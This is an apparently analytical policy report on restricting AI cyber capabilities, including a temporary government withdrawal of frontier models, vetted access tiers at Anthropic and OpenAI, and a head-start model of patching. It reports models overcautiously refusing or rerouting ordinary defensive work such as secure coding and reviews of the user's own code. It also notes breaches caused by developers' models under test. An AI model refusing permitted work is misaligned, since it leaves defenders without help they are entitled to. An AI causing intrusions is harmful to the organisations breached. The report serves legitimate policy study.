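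The letter argued that the order protected nobody because Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. But if those models are nearly as good, defenders could use them too and would lose little by giving up Fable. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

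The two claims are compatible if defenders lost more than attackers did, because equal losses would cancel out in Majumdar and Chavan's model. A greater loss for defenders is much easier to argue for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5.

Anyone could use Fable 5, so attackers lost it as well. Opus 4.8, which had been answering security requests flagged in Fable, remained available, so the withdrawal changed almost nothing for those requests. Defenders did lose Fable's help with work that its filters allowed, such as ordinary programming, and some may have had rules against replacing it with a Chinese model. Withdrawing Mythos 5 took a tool from vetted defenders and very little from attackers. SC Media puts the number of vetted organisations at about 200, while TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just extended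 access to hundreds in 15 countries. Korman pointed out that most defenders never had access to Mythos, but those who did were maintaining critical software that many others rely on.

How much they lost depends on the task. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, at fixing reported bugs but was well behind it at writing exploits. "Not uniquely good" is therefore reasonable for repair but an understatement for exploitation. Stamos himself makes a similar distinction in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, where he says that Fable could write proofs of concept but only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks.

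### The return of Fable, and the missing measurements

Fable was back in use by mid-July, when Hugging Face's responders tried it, so its withdrawal lasted less than five weeks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made limits on cyber abilities a condition of releasing US models. According to Forlini, the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards.

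The government's conditions may have made Fable's safeguards stricter, but they are not clearly to blame for the refusals at Hugging Face, because Fable was already rerouting security requests on the day it launched, before the order. The letter says Fable's protections were so aggressive that they became a joke among security professionals that day. To separate the effect of the conditions from that of the original safeguards, Anthropic would have to publish block rates for the same defensive tasks before 12 June and after Fable's return.

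The withdrawal could have served as a natural experiment, because defenders had a model, lost it suddenly for reasons unrelated to their own work, and then got it back. Organisations that relied on it could have compared how many flaws they found and fixed each week with and without it, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

Anthropic's figures for its own search of open-source software cover the period only roughly. The number of suspected flaws grew by about 200 a week between 22 May and 8 September, and by about 1,500 a week from then until 2 November. The withdrawal can't account for much of this difference, because even if the search had stopped completely for five weeks, the rate in the rest of the first period would have been only about 290 a week. Known patches grew by about 21 a week in the first period and 26 in the second, so maintainers' output hardly changed. Anthropic's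 staff may also have kept access to the models, in which case these figures wouldn't measure the effect on customers who lost it.

The withdrawal is also a weak test of what a permanent loss would do, because it lasted only a few weeks and the model had been available for just three days. Few organisations could have built their work around Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by 12 June. Many signatories of the letter were more concerned about the precedent, which Stamos told Axios was "that American models can't do defensive security research".

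### What practitioners reported

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, told TechCrunch in June that when Fable was asked to write secure code, its safeguards treated ordinary good programming practice as security work and sent the request to the weaker model. Suiche thought the filter reacted to keywords. A filter that responds to the whole topic could give the same impression, since the study of 2024 models in a student competition found that a request's subject predicted refusals much better than a few telltale words did. Either way, his complaint concerns work that prevents vulnerabilities and has no obvious use in an attack.

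*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) gives a more detailed first-hand account. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent that he helped to create. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible lines of attack and then refused to go further. Fable 5 tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead.

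This is good evidence that safeguards obstructed people checking their own code, which is the kind of work developers say they want to help. It is much weaker evidence that the project became less secure as a result. Ng doesn't say how long switching models took, how many flaws the open-weight models found, or whether Fable's fallback would have done as well. Ng also promotes open tools, and the team used OpenWorker itself to run the replacement models. Anthropic's decision in September to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities would probably have allowed much of the blocked review.

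Testers who need working exploits complain of inconsistent answers. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, reports that even vetted professionals say the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal the day after. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, considers this a serious problem for testers who have to reproduce a flaw to confirm it. Several of the summary's accounts seem to come from a TechCrunch article from the summer, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

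Inconsistent refusals can disrupt a tester's work more than predictable ones. A tester who knows that a model will never write an exploit can plan to use another tool from the start. If the model helps on Monday but refuses on Tuesday, the tester may lose a half-finished job or spend an hour rewording the request. Researchers could measure how common this is by repeating a fixed set of authorised requests every day for a month, with the same model and the same vetted account. The results would also help them distinguish changes in the safeguards from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

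InternetUA's summary also describes moves to models that people run themselves, but not all of these are a response to refusals. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, says that restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the zero-day dealer Crowdfense, says his company uses leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, and searches for flaws and builds exploits on its own systems to keep the details in-house. An unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have reason to work this way even if hosted models never refused. Hugging Face also valued keeping its data on its own systems. Counting the security teams that use open-weight models would therefore overstate how many left hosted models because of safeguards.

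These accounts come from people with a complaint, several of whom sell or promote an alternative, so they can't show how often defenders run into trouble. They are more useful for showing which work gets blocked and what people do next. Ng's team and Hugging Face both had the skill to switch models within days. The accounts include nobody who gave up on a repair after a refusal. Such people would matter most to the argument, but they would be hard for a reporter to find. Consultancies such as NCC Group could help by recording each refused request, what the tester did instead and how many hours that took.

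## Vetted access programmes and the case for differential access

When Hugging Face's responders ran into refusals in July, OpenAI and Anthropic already had schemes that relaxed safeguards for defenders they had vetted. Both companies have since rebuilt these schemes and opened them to more kinds of defender. The policy behind them, differential access, aims both to reduce refusals and to give defenders the strongest models first, so they can repair software before attackers have an equally good tool. How much this head start helps depends on whether the right people get access in time and how quickly they repair what they find.

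### What the policy involves

Ee and colleagues at IAPS define differential access as shaping access to AI in favour of defenders, and they match each of their three approaches to a level of risk. Under "Promote Access", the developer releases lower-risk capabilities openly and encourages important defenders to adopt them. Under "Manage Access", the developer controls the distribution of medium-risk capabilities and gives some defenders priority. Under "Deny by Default", the developer reserves higher-risk capabilities for selected defenders.

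Anthropic's current rules include something like all three. Anyone can use Claude to search their own source code for vulnerabilities or sort security alerts. Help with malware analysis may require an identity check, and only approved organisations get help with developing exploits. Ee and colleagues also recommend that developers consider the defender's role and maturity, so a power company's experienced testers might get access to a capability that a new consultancy would not.

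Ee and Kraprayoon describe the time that restrictions gain as an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They acknowledge that this buffer delays useful products, makes developers' claims about their models hard to verify, and separates "AI haves and have-nots".

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with a small group of organisations, and by June had extended access to hundreds. It also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which it described as a free scheme for professionals whose legitimate work was interrupted by its safeguards. That programme had one level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos.

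In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. They keep their existing access and need no new approval to use current models. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with OpenAI's stated terms for its own programme, now called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for a decision |
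|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | None set |
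| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Not given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Not given |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. They also need evidence of relevant work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability.

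Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. The main exception is organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. It applies its policies for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, so customers can't avoid the rules by using another company's cloud.

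No tier removes every limit. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service to make it unavailable), mass destruction of data, physical damage, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It warns that its filters may block some work that a tier allows. By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Anthropic's approval email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026) limited the recipient to the uses in its application and reserved Anthropic's right to narrow or revoke them.

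Anthropic's terms do not include the number of people or organisations it has admitted. Hundreds had access to Mythos in June, but that figure is a poor guide to the programme's current size because individuals can now apply.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started its scheme in February as a pilot alongside a new coding model (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In August, it replaced the levels it had used in May with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that the company also announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors. According to SiliconANGLE, Blue launched without support for checking whether a newly discovered vulnerability was exploitable, which OpenAI reserved for Red.

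Blue reduces refusals on several of OpenAI's general models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher who passes the company's checks still faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's best general model. Anthropic, by contrast, offers individuals Mythos 5.2 at its lowest tier.

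OpenAI may be more cautious with its newest models because of what it found while testing Astra. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that in August OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and had paused work on it until it met stricter security controls.

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and have a physical security key. OpenAI gave people who already had access until 1 October to meet the account-security requirements. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would not store the customer's requests. Some safeguards remain even for Red users, and OpenAI forbids all work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test.

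By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation may have several workspaces, so there could be fewer than 2,000 organisations. OpenAI doesn't break the total down by tier, so the total doesn't show how many can use the specialised cyber models.

### What a head start is worth

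Anthropic and OpenAI both give defenders early or fuller access, but a simple calculation shows how much the benefit depends on repair. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws on the day they get a new model, and attackers have an equally good one seven months, or 210 days, later. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 90 days, the number left when attackers catch up is

1,000 × (1/2)^(210/90), or about 200.

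If they take 270 days to repair half, about 580 remain. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Half repaired every 90 days | Half repaired every 270 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead | 200 | 580 |
| Defenders wait two weeks for access | 220 | 600 |
| The lead is only four months | 400 | 730 |
| Each patch takes 43 days to reach a system | 280 | 650 |
| Programmers add one new flaw a day | 300 | 750 |

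The original figures are too low for two reasons, shown in the last two rows. A flaw remains dangerous to a hospital until the hospital installs the patch, and programmers keep writing new flaws while others repair the old ones. If both problems occur together, the figures are higher still. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median, which may be too low for ordinary patches.

Speeding up repair matters much more than extending the lead by a few weeks. An extra month would leave about 40 fewer flaws in either column, while switching from the slow repair rate to the fast one would leave about 385 fewer. At the slow rate, defenders would need a 21-month lead to reduce the number to 200. Known patches for the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May suggest that half take at least 260 days to repair. That is close to the slow rate, though repair would be faster than this if Anthropic missed many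 patches.

The calculation assumes that attackers cannot find these flaws before day 210 and find all of them immediately afterwards. In reality, they will find some earlier and never find many others. The calculation is still useful for comparing policies because it shows how much time and repair each policy needs to achieve the same result.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory* makes a similar argument, using curves that show defenders catching up with what the best models can do before those abilities spread. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrative, so they aren't evidence that defenders are catching up. The paper also says defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code, which an outside attacker may not have. This advantage doesn't depend on a head start.

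### Small firms, volunteers and foreign defenders

Developers can favour organisations that already have good security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing members were mostly large US firms. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This makes sense when choosing whom to help first, but it disadvantages a single small hospital. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation, a small testing company must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show evidence of recent client work.

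Volunteer maintainers are now better off because they can apply for Defense Access as individuals and use Mythos to confirm vulnerabilities in their projects. They still can't get Red Team Access on their own, and an identity check is an obstacle for those who work under a pseudonym. A free licence also doesn't give volunteers more time to write patches.

OpenAI has made the largest commitment to small defenders. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and it aims for defenders to use this within six months. It is giving priority to water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, among others. OpenAI sets the price of the access it is subsidising, so the commitment may cost it much less than $1 billion. Utilities that come to rely on the tools will also need a way to pay for them once the subsidy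 ends.

Most small organisations need someone else to use the model for them. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat information among thousands of US public bodies, to give public-sector and water-system defenders guided training and direct help. Supporting a few hundred utilities well could help more than giving thousands a login they don't know how to use, though OpenAI has not said how many will take part.

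Foreign defenders also depend on US companies, and sometimes the US government, to decide whether they qualify. The June order against Anthropic's models singled out foreign nationals. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. This is a reasonable precaution, but it could count against a hospital because of national laws it doesn't control.

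Developers have taken some steps to widen access. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in the previous year. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to expand eligibility for Specialized Access in other countries. Outsiders can't tell whether these are exceptions or part of a general widening of access until developers publish approval and rejection rates by country and size of organisation.

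### Approval during an emergency

Two days is quick for vetting an applicant, but a victim with an intruder in its network needs access sooner. If Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic's present programme when the first request failed, approval might have arrived after the analysis was over. Customers who use Mythos through some cloud providers wait about five more business days after approval.

Security companies and large technology firms know that they will face incidents, so they can apply for vetted access before they need it. A small manufacturer may not have heard of these programmes until an attack has encrypted its files, but it could hire an incident-response company that has approval.

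Approved organisations still need to prepare, because their administrators often have to turn on the access themselves. OpenAI's reduced refusals, for example, are off by default. Anthropic strictly enforces seat limits in its two higher tiers. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, every workspace loses its special access until the number of seats falls again. A team that adds testers during a crisis could therefore cut off the whole organisation by accident.

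Developers can provide access faster when they choose to. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. A standing emergency scheme could offer similar help to any victim, with access limited to incident response and expiring after a few days. The risk would be modest, because help with reading an intruder's logs is much less useful to an impostor than help with building an exploit. Neither company's programme terms include such a scheme.

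### Stolen and misused accounts

A vetted account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, and approving more organisations creates more accounts to steal. If, hypothetically, each of 2,000 approved organisations had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given month, an average of two accounts would be stolen each month, and the chance of at least one theft in any month would be 86%.

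Developers therefore have to plan for thefts and limit what a thief gains from each one. Anthropic makes access keys for Defense Access expire within seven days. One of the stolen keys in the ShinyHunters case lasted about three weeks, so this limit would have cut its useful life by at least two-thirds. From 15 December, Anthropic will ban such keys from Defense Access and require phishing-resistant sign-in. OpenAI's physical keys for individuals serve the same purpose.

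These measures don't stop an authorised employee from misusing the model. Anthropic's seat limits and background checks reduce that risk, and retaining data lets its staff investigate suspicious use, but it also means that sensitive material leaves the defender's network. Records of a break-in can contain stolen passwords, customers' details and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Hugging Face kept this material on its own machines by using GLM-5.2, and any organisation with similar concerns would want to keep that option.

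The risk that accounts will be stolen or misused is a good reason to make exploit development harder to get than log analysis. A criminal with a stolen account gains little from log analysis, so this risk is a weak reason to withhold it.

### Two companies decide who is protected

OpenAI and Anthropic choose differently which defenders get their best models. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might repurpose the capabilities. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's current users. Either policy is defensible, but neither company is accountable to the people whose hospitals and utilities depend on its decision.

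The companies' own security record also weakens their claim to be good gatekeepers. McKinney and Python (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that large AI developers failed to take basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. The resulting breaches affected Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's website, among others, and the developers detected most of them only long afterwards. If a company can miss an intrusion by its own model for weeks, it may also be slow to notice misuse by a customer.

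For now, only developers can enforce these limits, because the models run on their servers. Giving the decision to a government would also have drawbacks, as the June withdrawal showed. A more modest improvement would leave the checks with developers but require them to publish their criteria and the number of applicants they reject, and let an independent body hear appeals. Under Anthropic's current terms, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

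### Open-weight models and the shrinking lead

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026), who writes about AI and security, argues that restriction is bound to fail, partly because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Saxe also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because specialist teams monitor their use.

Anthropic's threat reports count against that last claim, since espionage groups and criminals have used Claude extensively. But Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, supports part of Saxe's argument. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), she says malicious groups "don’t need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". If she is right, withholding the best model can't prevent most current attacks, which use familiar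 weaknesses.

It can still delay the harder ones. If the lead in the calculation shrinks from seven months to four, attackers find 150 to 200 more unrepaired flaws, but defenders have still fixed between a quarter and three-fifths of the total. Restrictions on exploit writing gain the most time because open-weight models are furthest behind in that skill.

A short lead over open-weight models affects how long a restriction should last. Once attackers can download a model that does a job equally well, restricting that job delays only the people who follow the rules. Developers could commit to reviewing each restriction when an open-weight model passes a published test of the same skill.

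### Wider release and self-hosted models

Saxe would make strong cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. He also thinks attackers with enough skill and money could already break into almost any organisation, so defenders have more to gain from AI.

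The head-start calculation can be adapted to test this by adding up the days each flaw stays unrepaired after attackers can exploit it. If defenders have a seven-month lead and repair half the remaining flaws every 270 days, immediate release to everyone would have to shorten that period to about 157 days to produce the same total. If defenders were already repairing half every 90 days, release would have to shorten the period to about 18 days.

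Release probably wouldn't achieve the first of these, because the patching records suggest that defenders are usually waiting for people to check reports, write fixes and install them, rather than for a better model. Saxe's argument is much stronger for work that attackers can already do equally well with an open-weight model, since defenders have no lead to lose there.

Saxe also wants US companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he thinks Chinese-controlled models running commands on servers in democratic countries are a greater danger than giving attackers more capability. OpenAI accepts that open models can help with cybersecurity, particularly where an organisation needs to keep its data on its own systems. Self-hosting also avoids the risk of a suspended account and is a sensible backup for a large security team, but it costs too much to be realistic for most clinics.

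### Access shared by an industry

A security company can use one approved account to protect many customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would let vetted vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services. By September, more than 35 products and services used Daybreak models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says access stays with the approved partner, which agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings.

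Anthropic's version is narrower. An approved company's staff can use Claude on a customer's systems and deliver a finished report or repaired code. Customers can also use certain defensive products if they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic reviews each service separately and doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt.

These arrangements address two of the strongest complaints about vetted access, because a hospital doesn't have to pass the checks or employ an AI specialist itself, and its provider can arrange approval before an emergency. A shared provider could also compare signs of an attack across its customers, which would probably help considerably, judging by Bono's model of spreading attention. However, someone who takes over the provider's account may reach many organisations at once. Hospitals that can't afford a commercial provider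 will need a public or subsidised one, such as MS-ISAC.

### Access run by governments

Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It would start by choosing which defenders to help first. It could begin with cloud companies and managed security providers, because they already serve many customers, or with energy, water, transport and communications, where a failure does the most harm. They would also give priority to open-source software that many sectors share.

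The programme would then turn models into tools that these organisations can use. National laboratories could provide digital copies of industrial control systems, so engineers could test automated repairs without risking a real water plant. Engineers would then work inside the organisations that have none of their own. The US health research agency ARPA-H already funds something similar for hospitals through UPGRADE, a programme of more than $40 million to build tools that find and patch vulnerabilities. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital for tests.

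Governments could fund defenders who will never be profitable customers, and officials answer to the public in ways that AI companies don't. But governments are slow to buy technology, and many also run offensive cyber operations, so an agency that learns of an unpatched flaw may be tempted to keep it secret. A US programme would also do little for a hospital in Kenya. Governments may do best to pay for tools and staff while several providers operate the models.

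### What governments have done and what OpenAI proposes

Anthropic already reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which gives officials influence over who may use its models to test power grids and payment systems. OpenAI has welcomed a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. It wants Congress to replace these measures with a lasting federal framework.

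OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, makes more specific proposals for cybersecurity. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that they could lose. It asks governments to require model developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in upgrading outdated defences, for stronger public institutions, and for defenders to get advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available.

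The blueprint is right to treat old software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as part of the problem. Its requirements for hosting companies could also matter for open-weight models, because many attackers would rent such a model instead of buying the hardware. However, a host can secure its own systems thoroughly without checking what its customers do. OpenAI would gain customers if governments spent more on AI for defence, so governments should compare its offer with open-weight models and with hiring more maintainers.

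OpenAI has been fairly consistent about who should have access. In April, its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan for "democratizing" AI cyber defence. TechInformed reported that the plan favoured giving a large group of trusted defenders access under tighter controls over limiting access to a few approved organisations, and that it included federal, state and local governments. Anthropic started with a much smaller group, but the two companies' access tiers have looked broadly alike since October.

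Official UK advice concentrates on using AI well. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, but says they can do a lot with AI agents. Vetted access removes some refusals, but a hospital still has to be careful about letting an AI agent change its network.

EU law places duties on software makers and AI developers. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its main security requirements apply from December 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law entitles European defenders to use a restricted model, so a European utility still depends on decisions by US AI companies and the US government.

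### When differential access is justified

The case for restricting access to an AI ability is strongest when attackers have no equally good substitute, defenders can use the time to repair systems, and the access checks delay attackers more than defenders. These conditions have to hold for the specific kind of work being restricted, because a model that leads at writing exploits may not lead at reading logs.

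Building complete exploits currently meets the first condition better than other work does. The best closed models do it more reliably than open-weight models, so a criminal would gain from using them, and authorised testers can usually plan far enough ahead to apply for access. Red Team Access and Daybreak Red are therefore reasonable in principle, but their waiting times should be shorter and small testing firms need a realistic way to qualify. High-risk testing of power grids justifies even stricter checks because there are few legitimate testers and a mistake could cause physical harm.

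Restrictions on searching one's own source code, writing patches and investigating an intrusion are much harder to justify. Attackers can get similar help elsewhere, while a few days' delay can seriously harm a victim. Developers have good reason to monitor this work, and perhaps to verify the identity of users who analyse malware, but they should offer emergency access and let defenders keep a local model in reserve.

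Even a well-chosen restriction does little good if nobody repairs the flaws. At the slow repair rate in the calculation, more than half of them remain after seven months. A developer that withholds a model to protect the public should therefore help pay to check reports and to write and install patches, as well as to find more vulnerabilities. It should also publish how many defenders it admits and rejects, how long they wait and how much they repair. The developer should relax the restriction if these figures show that defenders aren't using their head start, or if open-weight models have already caught up.
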